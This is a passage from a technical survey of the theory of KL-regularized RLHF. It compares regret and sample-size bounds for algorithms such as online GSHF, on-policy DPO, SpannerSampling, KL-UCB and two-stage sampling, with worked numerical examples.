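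No bonus helps if the reference probability is exactly zero. The learner then never tries the response, and any policy that did use it would incur an infinite penalty. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that π_ref gives every response positive probability. A neural network's output layer satisfies this in principle, but developers often sample only from the likeliest tokens at each step, which sets the other probabilities to zero. (Some practical exploration bonuses even favour responses that the reference policy already prefers.)

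### Comparing every response with the reference policy

Xiong and colleagues also analyse online GSHF without the enhancer, a version that uses no optimism. The second response always comes from the reference policy, and the main policy πₜ still uses the maximum-likelihood reward, now fitted to both an offline dataset and the online comparisons so far.

To see what it needs, measure features from the reference policy's average and split the gap:

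J(π\*) − J(πₜ) = ⟨θ\* − θ̂, φ(π\*) − φ(π_ref)⟩ + ⟨θ̂ − θ\*, φ(πₜ) − φ(π_ref)⟩ − (1/η) KL(π\* ‖ πₜ).

The second inner product involves the current policy and the reference policy, which are the two that people are comparing, so the elliptical potential lemma bounds it, as it did for optimism. The first inner product involves π\*, which the learner does not sample from. Optimism removed this term, but without optimism the offline data have to control it.

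Theorem 2 makes this precise. With m comparisons per round and the same number of rounds T as before, there is with high probability a round t₀ in which

J(π\*) − J(π at round t₀) ≲ √(d/(γ²m)) + β ‖φ(π\*) − φ(π_ref)‖_Σ⁻¹ − (1/η) KL(π\* ‖ π at round t₀).

Here β is of order √(d log T)/γ, and Σ includes both the offline comparisons and the online ones up to that round. (The published statement writes the KL divergence once in each direction. The proof supports the direction shown here.)

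For an explicit rate, Xiong and colleagues assume that the offline data alone satisfy

‖φ(π\*) − φ(π_ref)‖_Σoff⁻¹ ≤ C (mT)^(α − 1)

for a constant C and a coverage exponent α between 0 and 1. A smaller α means better coverage. They show that α is about 1/2 when the offline dataset is about as large as the total number of online comparisons mT and covers the direction v = φ(π\*) − φ(π_ref). Covering v means that Σ_off is at least B²I + c n_off vvᵀ for some constant c > 0, where n_off is the number of offline comparisons. The uncertainty about v is then at most 1/√(c n_off). Their proof has an extra √d in this step, which is unnecessary because vvᵀ has only one non-zero eigenvalue.

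They consider it realistic for the offline and online datasets to be of comparable size, since LLaMA 2 used 1.5 million offline comparisons and 1.4 million online ones. With 1.4 million online comparisons and α = 1/2, the factor (mT)^(α − 1) is 0.0008. If the offline dataset had only about 1,200 comparisons, the square root of the online number, α would be about 3/4 and the factor would be 0.029.

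This rate doesn't include any benefit from the online data covering π\*, so it is no better than the rate for pessimistic offline learning under the same assumption. Xiong and colleagues expect the online data to help more in practice, because comparisons between πₜ and π_ref become more informative about v as πₜ approaches π\*. But Theorem 2 doesn't quantify this effect.

### Coverage that improves from round to round

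*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) does quantify it for a related algorithm. In each round, the learner draws both responses from its current policy, collects n labels and runs DPO on the new batch. The KL penalty always uses the original model as its reference. The algorithm has no bonus, enhancer or offline dataset.

The analysis builds on a likelihood-ratio bound like the one above. Let w = ηθ be the reward weights multiplied by η, and suppose the current estimate ŵ is within a distance ρ of the true w\*. If ‖φ‖ ≤ 1, then η times the reward error is at most ρ, so the probabilities that the current policy and the best policy π\* give any response differ by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). As the estimate improves, this factor falls towards 1, and the next batch becomes more informative about π\*.

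They measure coverage by C(ρ), the largest factor by which the covariance of the features under π\* can exceed their covariance under a policy within distance ρ. It is at most e^(2ρ) and may be much smaller. Ignoring logarithms, one round takes the distance from ρ to a new value ρ′ with

(ρ′)² ≤ (A/n) C(ρ),

where A depends on d, η and the reward range but not on ρ.

For example, we can start at ρ = 5, use the worst case C(ρ) = e^(2ρ), and choose the batch size so that the first round halves the distance.

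| Round | Distance before | Coverage factor | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,000 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 148 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 1.04 | 0.017 |

Once coverage is close to 1, only the label noise of a single batch remains, and further rounds of this size hardly help. The method can fail at the start. With a batch a quarter of the size, the first round would guarantee only a distance of 5, which is no progress.

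The theorem assumes error-free Bradley–Terry labels, a reward that is linear in known features, and a feature covariance under π\* of at least λ > 0 in every direction. It also assumes that C(ρ) grows regularly, a mild assumption because the bound e^(2ρ) can always replace C(ρ). If n is above a threshold proportional to C(R), where R is the largest allowed ‖w‖, the distance shrinks geometrically until it reaches the noise level of one batch.

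For rewards of bounded size, reaching a distance of ε takes on the order of

R²/ε² + C(R) log(R/ε)

comparisons in total, up to logarithms. Kim and colleagues also prove that any method using only pairs from the reference policy needs at least order C(R)/ε² in the worst case. With R = 5, C(R) = 22,000 and ε = 0.1, and with constants dropped, that is 2.2 million comparisons offline against four rounds of 22,000 online. The suboptimality gap is at most ε²/η, so in terms of the gap g, the online total is of order η/g plus a coverage term that grows only like log(1/g).

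Coverage still sets the size of the first batch, but it no longer multiplies the data needed for each further gain in accuracy. The constants can be large, however. With d = 10, η = 10, unit reward weights and λ at its maximum of 0.1, A is about 28 million. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on practical alignment tasks, on-policy DPO outperformed offline DPO.

A second algorithm in the same paper removes the coverage threshold. It draws half of each batch from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, chosen in advance to minimise the worst-case uncertainty about any response. Two rounds of about dR²/ε² comparisons each are then enough, and this number does not depend on C(R) or λ. But computing the distribution requires the feature vector of every possible response to every prompt. A language model's possible responses cannot all be listed, so the learner first has to find the useful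 ones.

### The cost of finding a good response

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two quantities that the other bounds do not distinguish: the number of responses for which the learner gets feedback and the number it has to generate, most of which may never get feedback. They study numerical rewards and note that their main algorithms extend readily to comparisons.

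An optimistic learner can keep the first cost low however poor the reference policy's coverage is, as the regret bound of order d√T/γ showed. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do the same for the second. In their framework, the learner knows the features of a response only after a model has generated it. It may sample from the reference policy or from any Gibbs policy with linear rewards. With rewards in a range of 1, every algorithm must either get feedback on at least an eighth as many responses as exist, or generate at least on the order of

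min(e^(d/(2η²)), e^(η/2), C)

responses. Here C is an upper limit on the single-policy coverage coefficient C^π\*.

The proof uses a problem with one good response among many poor ones. The reference policy gives the good response very low probability, and so does a Gibbs policy unless its weights point almost exactly towards θ\*. The learner can find the response by searching for those weights, which takes exponentially many attempts in the dimension d, or by sampling from the reference policy about C times. Optimism doesn't help, because a bonus can only direct sampling towards a response whose features the learner knows.

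At η = 10 and d = 1,000, the first two terms in the minimum are both 148, so the theorem gives only a modest bound. At η = 30 and d = 27,000, they are both 3.3 million. If the one-in-a-million response really is better by 1, the best policy at η = 20 uses it 99.8 per cent of the time. The coverage coefficient is then close to a million, which is also the average number of reference samples needed to see that response once.

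Foster and colleagues match the lower bound, up to polynomial factors, with an algorithm called SpannerSampling:

1. The learner draws many pairs from the reference policy but requests rewards only for those whose feature difference is still uncertain. The number of requests stays bounded however many pairs it draws.
2. It then fits the reward repeatedly and samples from a Gibbs policy that treats the estimated reward difference as zero wherever uncertainty is still high. It compares these samples with responses from the reference policy.

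All sampling starts from the reference policy. To sample from a Gibbs policy, the learner draws responses from the reference policy, accepting each with probability proportional to exp(ηr), until it accepts one. This takes about C draws on average. The final policy works the same way, so each answer the deployed system gives also takes about C draws.

For rewards in a range of 1, the algorithm needs about ηd²/min(ε, 1/η) rewards and about Cη² times the square of that number in generated responses. With d = 10, η = 10, ε = 0.01 and C = 22,000, this is 100,000 rewards and 2 × 10¹⁶ generated responses, ignoring constants and logarithms. Nobody could run the algorithm at this scale, although it is efficient in the theorist's sense that the resources it needs are polynomial in C and the other quantities.

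Training a model to produce the right responses directly would take less computation, but Foster and colleagues show that this has limits too. No algorithm that explores only with Gibbs policies for linear rewards, and outputs such a policy, can be both data-efficient and polynomial-time, even if its running time may grow polynomially with C and e^η. SpannerSampling falls outside this class because of its extra sampling.

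Xiong and colleagues suggest reaching the final policy through a sequence of intermediate policies with gradually weaker KL penalties. In their example, which corresponds to η = 10 and a reward gap of 1, rejection sampling directly from π_ref accepts about one response in 22,000. With eleven steps, each step accepts about 40 per cent. This saving requires a model for each intermediate policy to sample from. If every sample started from π_ref and had to pass all eleven tests, the overall acceptance rate would still be about one in 22,000.

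Exploring token by token can also reduce the computation needed. Suppose the best policy is 1.2 times as likely as the reference policy to choose each token of a 100-token response. It is then about 83 million times as likely to produce the whole response. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose computation depends on a token-level coefficient instead of this ratio, but it requires the best policy to have a simple linear form at every token.

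### Several reference policies

A developer with several good starting models can penalise distance from all of them. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, give the exact solution for a penalty of (1/η) Σᵢ αᵢ KL(π ‖ πᵢ), where the weights αᵢ sum to 1. Adding the logarithms gives

Σᵢ αᵢ KL(π ‖ πᵢ) = KL(π ‖ π̄) − log F, with π̄(a) = Πᵢ πᵢ(a)^αᵢ / F,

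where F makes the probabilities sum to one. F does not depend on π, so the problem is the same as before with π̄, a weighted geometric mean, as the only reference policy. If π̄ covers all policies within a given KL distance of it, their bound on the suboptimality gap falls as 1/n.

Adding a second reference model can make a rare response much easier to find. Suppose one model produces the response once in a million samples, the other produces it once in a hundred, and the two are weighted equally. The response then has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴ under π̄, and a bonus of 1 at η = 10 raises this to at least about 69 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent using the first model alone. However, if either model gives the response a probability of zero, so does π̄, and the learner can never try it.

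Reversing the KL divergence to KL(πᵢ ‖ π) replaces the geometric mean with an ordinary weighted average. The combined reference policy then covers every response that at least one of the models can produce. Aminian and colleagues prove only a 1/√n rate for this case. The slower rate may come from their proof more than from the problem, since Zhao, Ji and colleagues later proved the faster rate for forward KL, using pessimism with numerical rewards.

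## Does the KL penalty reduce the number of samples needed?

The regret bound for optimism originally grew as √T, the same rate as for a bandit without a KL penalty, and its proof dropped a KL term. Later proofs make full use of the penalty and show that regret grows more slowly, because near the best policy a small error in the estimated reward lowers the objective only in proportion to the square of the error.

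### From a linear loss to a quadratic one

The suboptimality gap equals (1/η) KL(π̂ ‖ π\*), averaged over prompts. To see how it depends on the reward, let Δ = r̂ − r\* be the error in the reward that the learner acts on, including any bonus. As in the offline proof, let π_s be the Gibbs policy for r\* + sΔ, which moves from π\* at s = 0 to π̂ at s = 1. For a fixed prompt, differentiating the Gibbs formula gives the rate at which each probability changes:

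dπ_s(a)/ds = η π_s(a) (Δ(a) − E_π_s[Δ]).

To get the rate of change of J, multiply each of these rates by r\*(a) − (1/η) log(π_s(a)/π_ref(a)) and add them up. For a Gibbs policy that factor is −sΔ(a) plus a constant, and the constant has no effect because the changes in probability sum to zero. So J(π_s) falls at the rate ηs Var_π_s(Δ), where the variance is over responses drawn from π_s. Adding up the fall from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

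J(π\*) − J(π̂) = η ∫₀¹ s Var_π_s(Δ) ds.

The integral of s is ½, so the gap is at most η/2 times the largest variance along the path. Wang and colleagues derive the same variance using the mean value theorem. An error that is the same for every response doesn't affect the variance. This suits preference data, which can't be used to detect such errors.

One example has two responses, a uniform reference policy, η = 1 and a true reward difference of 0.85. An optimistic learner uses 1.27 as the difference, the upper end of the 95% interval after 100 comparisons. It gives the better response 78 per cent of the time, while the optimal policy gives it 70 per cent of the time. The older proof bounds the suboptimality by the error, 0.42, times the distance the policy has moved from the reference, 0.78 − 0.50, which gives 0.12. The actual suboptimality is 0.016. The table repeats the calculation for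 smaller errors, roughly those the learner would have after 400 and 10,000 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Optimistic difference | Linear bound | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.27 | 0.118 | 0.0163 |
| 400 | 1.06 | 0.051 | 0.0043 |
| 10,000 | 0.892 | 0.0088 | 0.00018 |

The reward error shrinks like 1/√n, and so does the linear bound, while the suboptimality gap shrinks like 1/n. Reaching a gap of ε should then take on the order of 1/ε samples instead of 1/ε². But the variance is taken under π_s, which depends on the unknown r\* and from which the learner has collected no data.

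### Two stages of sampling

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* gets around this by assuming that the reference policy covers every response well enough. Its algorithm uses no bonus and changes the sampling policy only once. The version for numerical ratings runs as follows:

1. The learner collects m ratings of responses from π_ref, fits a reward by least squares and computes its Gibbs policy. This is the intermediate policy.
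2. It collects n ratings of responses from the intermediate policy, refits the reward to both datasets and outputs the Gibbs policy for the new fit.

The first stage only has to estimate the reward roughly, with an error below 1/η on every response. With the all-policy coverage coefficient D² from the offline results, the squared error on any response is at most D² times the mean squared error under π_ref. If rewards lie between 0 and B and the reward class contains N functions, that mean is about B² log N/m after m ratings. About η²D²B² log N ratings are therefore enough.

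At that accuracy, the exponential factors from the previous section are bounded by a constant. Two rewards each within 1/η of the truth are within 2/η of each other, so their Gibbs policies differ by a factor of at most e⁴, about 55, however large η is. Data from the intermediate policy therefore cover every π_s. The gap is at most a constant times η multiplied by the mean squared error under the intermediate policy, and a sample size n of order ηB² log N/ε reduces it to ε.

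The coverage coefficient affects only the first stage, so it adds to the sample size instead of multiplying it. The table compares three bounds for η = 10 and D² = 1,000, omitting B, log N and constant factors. The first two bounds use ratings only of responses drawn from π_ref.

| Target gap ε | π_ref only, linear proof: D²/ε² | π_ref only, quadratic proof: ηD²/ε | Two stages: η²D² + η/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
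| 0.01 | 10 million | 1 million | 101,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 billion | 10 million | 110,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100 billion | 100 million | 200,000 |

At ε = 0.01, the first stage accounts for nearly all of the samples in the two-stage method, and the learner needs those samples even for a rough answer. For linear rewards, some sampling policy always brings D² down to about d, but a fine-tuned language model may not be close to that policy.

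For Bradley–Terry comparisons, *Sharp Analysis* gives the same two sample sizes with B² replaced by e^B. It also considers requiring π_ref to cover only policies within a KL divergence of 2ηB, an assumption that neither implies nor follows from the one about D². The sample size is then of order Cη/ε, where C is the largest probability ratio among those policies. As before, coverage multiplies the sample size, and the paper leaves open whether this is necessary.

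The practical advantage of two stages is that people can label the data in two large batches. According to the paper, an algorithm that alternates between labelling and retraining may need many more rounds, on the order of A if there are A unrelated responses.

### What no algorithm can avoid

*Sharp Analysis* also proves a lower bound. For η > 4 and ε < 1/256, every algorithm needs at least on the order of

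min(η/ε, 1/ε²) × log N

samples on some problem, whether people give ratings or preferences. At η = 10 and ε = 0.003, the two terms in the minimum are 3,300 and 111,000. The two-stage algorithm matches the first term once ε is small enough for its second stage to dominate, apart from factors that depend on the reward range.

Two responses are enough to see where both terms come from. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, the true reward difference is −u, and the learner believes it is +u. The identity for the gap then gives

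gap = u tanh(ηu/2).

The gap is about ηu²/2 when ηu is small and about u when ηu is large. Telling −u from +u takes on the order of 1/u² ratings, so to bring the gap down to ε the learner needs about η/ε ratings in the first case and 1/ε² in the second. If the class contains every assignment of +u or −u to k separate prompts, then N = 2^k and the learner has to solve k such problems, which produces the factor log N.

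The faster rate applies when ε is below about 1/η. This threshold is higher when the penalty is stronger, so with a weak penalty the learner must already be very accurate before the faster rate applies.

### KL-UCB

The two-stage algorithm fails if the reference policy rarely produces responses that matter. Zhao and colleagues drop the coverage assumption and use optimism instead. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, works with numerical ratings: the learner sees r\*(x, a) plus noise for one response at a time. The true reward belongs to a known class of N functions with values between 0 and 1. In each round t, the learner does the following:

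1. It receives a prompt xₜ, draws a response aₜ from its current policy and observes a rating.
2. It fits r̂ₜ by least squares to all the ratings so far.
3. It computes Uₜ(x, a), the uncertainty behind the eluder dimension, for single responses instead of pairs and using only rewards in the confidence set.
4. It adds the bonus bₜ(x, a) = min(1, βUₜ(x, a)) and adopts the Gibbs policy for r̂ₜ + bₜ.

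The confidence set contains every reward in the class whose summed squared difference from r̂ₜ on past responses, plus a small ridge λ, is at most β². With β² = 16 log(NT/δ), a standard inequality for least squares shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted reward's summed squared error is at most β²/2 in every round. If λ is also at most β²/2, the true reward is in the set and r̂ₜ + bₜ is at least r\* everywhere. (The published theorem sets β itself to 16 log(NT/δ), but the proof uses this value for β².)

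A bonus of this size can stay large for many ratings. With a million candidate rewards, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, β² is 416. If a response has nothing in common with the others, its bonus can stay at the maximum of 1 until it has about 416 ratings, and can still be 0.1 after 41,600.

### The proof, and where it needs optimism

The proof has four steps. Let r̃ be the reward that produced the current policy πₜ, i.e. the previous round's fitted reward plus its bonus, and let Δ = r̃ − r\*.

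**Keep the normalising constants.** Zhao and colleagues first write the gap for a prompt exactly as

J(π\*) − J(πₜ) = (1/η) log Z_r\* − (1/η) log Z_r̃ + E_πₜ[r̃ − r\*].

Earlier proofs bounded the sum of the first two terms above by zero, because an optimistic reward has the larger normalising constant. This left only the linear term E_πₜ[Δ], which leads to a bound of order √T. But when Δ is small, the difference between the constants almost cancels the linear term.

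**Follow the reward from r\* to r̃.** Both sides of the equation are zero when r̃ = r\*. Differentiating along the path, as at the start of this section, gives the variance formula. A variance is at most the mean square, so

J(π\*) − J(πₜ) ≤ η ∫₀¹ s E_π_s[Δ²] ds.

The KL-UCB proof also uses optimism to justify this step, but the step holds without it. The dropped term is the square of E_π_s[Δ], which cannot be negative whatever the sign of the errors.

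**Move the average to the current policy.** This is where the proof needs optimism. The covariance argument from the offline proof applies with the sign reversed: because Δ ≥ 0 for every response, E_π_s[Δ²] is largest at s = 1. There π_s is πₜ, the policy that generates the next response, and

J(π\*) − J(πₜ) ≤ (η/2) E_πₜ[Δ²].

The paper has η instead of η/2 because it uses the mean value theorem rather than the integral. In the online setting, the average under πₜ is the useful one, because the learner can collect data from πₜ.

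The inequality can fail badly when Δ is negative. Suppose response A has a known reward of 0.5, and response C has a true reward of 1 but an estimated reward of 0. With a uniform reference policy and η = 10, the learner gives C only 0.7 per cent of the time, and its gap is 0.49. But the bound, (η/2) E_πₜ[Δ²], is only 0.03, because the average gives C almost no weight. If instead C has a true reward of 0 and an estimated reward of 1, the gap is again 0.49, but the learner gives C 99 per cent of the time and the bound is 5.0. The learner can correct this second error almost at once, whereas under the first it gets a rating for C only about once in 150 rounds.

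**Add up the squared bonuses.** In the confidence set's good case, Δ is at most twice the bonus. The regret is therefore at most 2η times the sum over rounds of the average squared bonus under πₜ. The eluder dimension d_R of the reward class limits the sum of squared uncertainties on the responses actually drawn, and the expected sum is close to the realised one, as it was for the √T bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

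Regret = O(η d_R log(N_R T/δ)),

where N_R is the number of rewards in the class, called N above. The √T proof had to apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to turn a sum of uncertainties into a sum of squares, and that step introduced the √T. Here the squares are already present.

By the usual conversion from regret to sample size, reaching a suboptimality gap of ε takes on the order of η d_R log N_R/ε ratings, up to logarithmic factors. For linear rewards, d_R and log N_R are each about d times a logarithm of T, so the "logarithmic" regret is of order ηd² log² T.

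The constants are still large. With a million candidate rewards, an eluder dimension of 100, η = 10 and δ = 0.05, this proof guarantees an average gap of 0.01 after about 190 million rounds. The linear proof for the same algorithm needs about 4.1 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the faster rate fits developers' experience of improving models with 52 billion or 671 billion parameters using only tens of thousands of samples or a few thousand training steps. The theory also predicts that fewer samples are needed, but its bounds are too loose to be informative at that scale, and a good pretrained model could account for much of the efficiency.

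### Preferences instead of ratings

Zhao and colleagues say their results extend readily to preferences, but they do not carry out the extension. The main change is that the learner can estimate only differences in reward, so the bonus needs a baseline.

The optimistic algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* supplies one, because it draws the second response of each pair from the previous round's policy. When the penalty is a KL divergence, the four steps apply to a method of this kind as follows. Measure every reward from its average under the previous policy, which changes no Gibbs policy. Set the bonus for a response to the confidence radius times the uncertainty of its reward relative to that average. By Jensen's inequality, the square of this uncertainty is at most the average squared uncertainty of the pairs that the learner could draw, so the eluder dimension for reward differences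 limits the sum. The confidence set for preferences has a squared radius of order log(N/δ)/γ, and the regret of the first policy is therefore of order

η d_E log(NT/δ)/γ,

where d_E is that eluder dimension. This assumes Bradley–Terry labels and a finite class that contains the true reward. The previous policy works as a baseline because the learner knows it before the round begins.

For other penalties, the size of the quadratic loss depends on the curvature of the divergence. An f-divergence penalty is (1/η) E_ref[f(π/π_ref)] for a convex function f. If we repeat the derivation of the gap identity with this penalty, the weight π_s(a) in the variance becomes π_ref(a)/f″(π_s(a)/π_ref(a)). For KL, f(u) = u log u and f″(u) = 1/u, so the weight is π_s(a) again. With f(u) = (u − 1)²/2 for the χ² penalty, f″(u) = 1 and the weight is at most π_ref(a). Errors then matter only where the reference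 policy puts probability, and samples from it suffice. This is why the offline result for χ² in an earlier section needed neither pessimism nor a coverage coefficient.

Wang and colleagues' GP-UCB algorithm, for general preferences, instead uses uncertainty only to decide what to ask people about, and adds nothing to the estimate. It takes the first response from the policy that is optimal for the maximum-likelihood model, then chooses the second response as the one whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. Wang and colleagues describe BT-UCB as the corresponding rule for the Bradley–Terry model.

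Their proof for GP-UCB also works for a Bradley–Terry reward. Let G be the gap of the greedy policy π̂. Since π̂ is optimal for r̂, G is at most the sum over responses of (π\*(a) − π̂(a))(r\*(a) − r̂(a)). This is at most the total difference between the two policies, ‖π\* − π̂‖₁, multiplied by M, the largest error on any response relative to the average error under π̂. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds this difference by the KL divergence, gives

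‖π\* − π̂‖₁ ≤ √(2 KL(π̂ ‖ π\*)) = √(2ηG).

So G ≤ √(2ηG) M. The gap G appears on both sides, and solving for it gives G ≤ 2ηM², which is quadratic in M instead of linear. Because the algorithm picks the most uncertain second response, M² is at most the squared radius times the squared uncertainty of the pairs it actually compares.

This argument averages under the same policy throughout, so it needs neither the sign of the error nor the factor e^(2η). In the example with A and C, the learner would still mostly answer A, but it would keep asking people to compare A with C until C's reward was clear. However, the second response can be terrible, and these regret bounds do not count it. Finding the most uncertain response also means searching over everything the model could write.

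For BT-UCB, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite class that contains the true reward, Wang and colleagues state a regret of

Õ(min{η d_BT, √(d_BT T)}),

where d_BT is the eluder dimension for reward differences and Õ hides logarithms, including log N. The second term in the minimum no longer contains η.

### When the penalty becomes weak

As the penalty weakens, the problem should approach an ordinary bandit rather than become infinitely hard, so a bound proportional to η is too loose when η is large. Wang and colleagues show that KL-UCB also has regret of order √(d_R T log(N_R T/δ)), whatever η is. This proof uses the linear bound. The algorithm is the same, so the learner does not have to know which of the two regret bounds is smaller.

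With the constants derived above, the two bounds cross when the average gap they guarantee is 2/η. The linear proof gives the better guarantee until then, and the quadratic proof does afterwards. The formula u tanh(ηu/2) shows the same change in the loss itself. In the table, the learner again has the sign of the reward difference wrong, and u is the size of the error that would remain after roughly 1/u² ratings.

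| Ratings | Error u | Gap at η = 10 | Gap at η = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000005 | 0.0005 |

At η = 10, each hundredfold increase in data reduces the gap about a hundredfold. At η = 1,000, the first increase reduces it only tenfold, as in an ordinary bandit, and the penalty starts to help at around a million ratings.

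The sharpest results are for the simplest case, in which one prompt has K responses with unrelated rewards. The general theorem gives a regret of order ηK² here, ignoring logarithms, because log N_R and the eluder dimension both grow in proportion to K. Using a separate bonus for each response reduces the bound to order ηK log² T. After n ratings of a response, its squared bonus is about log(KT/δ)/n. Summing this over the response's ratings gives two logarithmic factors, and summing over the responses gives the factor of K.

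*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound of order ηK log² T for KL-UCB and a lower bound of order ηK log T, so the two differ only by a factor of log T. It also shows that when the penalty is weak, the regret no longer depends on η and is of order √(KT log T), up to other logarithmic factors. The linear proof gives the same upper bound, since the sum of √(log T/n) over all the ratings is at most a constant times √(KT log T).

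If we ignore constants, the two upper bounds cross when η is about √(T/(K log³ T)). For ten responses and a million rounds, they cross at η ≈ 6. At η = 10, the logarithmic bound is smaller only after about 3.4 million rounds. So a penalty that is too weak to help in a small study may help in a large one.

As with offline data, making the penalty negligible by raising η to about 1/ε brings the number of samples needed back to the order of 1/ε².

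### Several steps

Zhao and colleagues extend KL-UCB to problems with several steps, such as conversations or tasks with tools, where each action affects the states that follow. At each of the H steps, the model observes a state, receives a numerical reward and incurs a KL penalty.

Let Q\*_h(s, a) be the highest value the model can still achieve after taking action a in state s at step h, counting future penalties. The best policy at each step is the Gibbs policy for Q\*_h, and the value of a state is

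V\*_h(s) = (1/η) log E_ref[exp(ηQ\*_h(s, a))].

This is the one-step formula for the maximum, with Q\*_h as the reward. Before each episode, the algorithm, KL-LSVI-UCB, works backwards from the last step. At step h it uses least squares to predict the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state, adds a bonus, and uses the formula above to estimate the value of the current state. It then plays the episode with the resulting Gibbs policies.

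The standard proof expresses the gap as a sum of prediction errors over the H steps. That sum is linear in the errors, so it leads back to √T. The new proof starts from the best policy and replaces it with the learned one a step at a time. Two neighbouring policies in this sequence differ at a single step and behave optimally afterwards, so the difference between their values is a one-step gap with Q\*_h as the true reward. The four-step argument bounds each difference by a squared error. The error at a step is at most the sum of the expected prediction errors from there to the end, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

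Regret = O(ηH² d log(NTH/δ)).

Here d is the sum of the eluder dimensions at the H steps, and N is the number of combinations of value and bonus functions that one backward step can involve.

If every step has the same eluder dimension, the regret bound grows as H³, so the bound for a five-step task is about 125 times that for a single step. The theorem also assumes that all the values Q\*_h lie between 0 and 1. If only the immediate rewards lie in that range, the bound gains another factor of H. A stronger assumption is Bellman completeness, which requires that applying a Bellman backup to any function in the class gives another function in the class. This is hard to check for a neural network, and enlarging the class can make the assumption fail.

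Zhao and colleagues note that Tiapkin and colleagues had already reached the 1/ε rate for multi-step problems with a KL penalty. Those algorithms only have to produce a good final policy and can perform poorly while learning, whereas KL-LSVI-UCB also keeps regret logarithmic throughout. Its guarantee requires a numerical reward at every step, so it does not cover feedback in which a person only says which of two whole conversations was better.

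## How do the bounds grow with feature dimension and reward range?

Halving ε doubles the number of samples needed under the fast rate and quadruples it under the slow one. For a language model, d and 1/γ can matter more than ε, because the feature dimension d can be in the thousands and 1/γ grows exponentially with the reward range.

### The online bounds compared

For linear rewards, the KL-UCB bound of η d_R log N_R/ε becomes roughly ηd²/ε. The elliptical potential lemma limits the eluder dimension d_R to about 2d log(1 + T/d). Covering the ball of possible weights so that every reward is within 1/T of a covering point's reward takes about (2BT)^d points, so log N_R is about d log(2BT). Multiplying the two and dropping constants and logarithms gives d². The logarithms aren't small, though. With d = 10, B = 1 and T = 10,000, the two factors are about 138 and 99, and their product is about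 14,000 instead of 100.

The table gives the sample size each online bound requires for linear rewards, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. It includes SE-POPO, an algorithm from *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025). SE-POPO's bound contains a power of the reward range R instead of γ.

| Method | Feedback | ε | d | η | Reward range |
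|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online GSHF, Xiong and colleagues | preferences | 1/ε² | d² | none | 1/γ² |
| Optimism with the likelihood-ratio ellipsoid | preferences | 1/ε² | d² | none | 1/γ |
| Randomised exploration, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | preferences | 1/ε² | d³ | no KL penalty | 1/γ |
| SE-POPO, Chen and colleagues | preferences | 1/ε² | d² | penalty must vanish | R⁷ |
| Two-stage sampling, *Sharp Analysis* | ratings or preferences | 1/ε | d | η | B² or e^B |
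| KL-UCB, Zhao and colleagues | ratings | 1/ε | d² | η | fixed at [0, 1] |
| KL-UCB's argument applied to preferences | preferences | 1/ε | d² | η | 1/γ |

The entry for two-stage sampling assumes good coverage and leaves out the samples used in the first stage. The last row is the extension derived in the previous section. Zhao and colleagues compare KL-UCB's bound with GSHF's but omit the exponential factor that learning from preferences adds to GSHF's bound. Wu and colleagues also reach 1/ε from preferences, using greedy sampling, but their proof relies on probability ratios that can grow exponentially with η.

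Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid searching the confidence set by drawing reward weights from a Gaussian around the estimate and acting on the draw. In d dimensions, a typical draw lies √d standard deviations from the centre, which adds a factor of √d to the regret and hence a factor of d to the sample size.

### Requirements for 10, 100 and 1,000 features

The next table uses ε = 0.01, η = 10 and B = 1. The entries are orders of magnitude only, with constants and logarithms dropped.

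| | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSHF, d²/(γ²ε²) | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Likelihood-ratio ellipsoid, d²/(γε²) | 5 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Fast rate with preferences, ηd²/(γε) | 5 × 10⁵ | 5 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Fast rate with ratings, ηd²/ε | 10⁵ | 10⁷ | 10⁹ |

Even at the fast rate, the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected online for LLaMA 2 would be enough for only about 17 features. The 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B would require about 85 billion comparisons.

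The number of features may overstate the difficulty, because the elliptical potential depends on the log-determinant of Σₙ, and directions in which responses hardly differ add little to it. Suppose the average information per comparison falls off as 1/i² across 4,096 directions. With a ridge of 1, the log-determinant after a million comparisons is about 2,300, compared with 22,500 if the same total information were spread evenly. But an optimistic learner looks for directions with little data, so we can't assume this falloff in advance.

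### Is the dependence on d necessary?

Lower bounds for dueling bandits, which use preference feedback and usually have no KL penalty, show that how regret grows with the feature dimension d depends on the number of available responses. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2023) gives an algorithm whose regret over T rounds is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. This matches a lower bound that Bengs and colleagues proved for response sets exponentially large in d.

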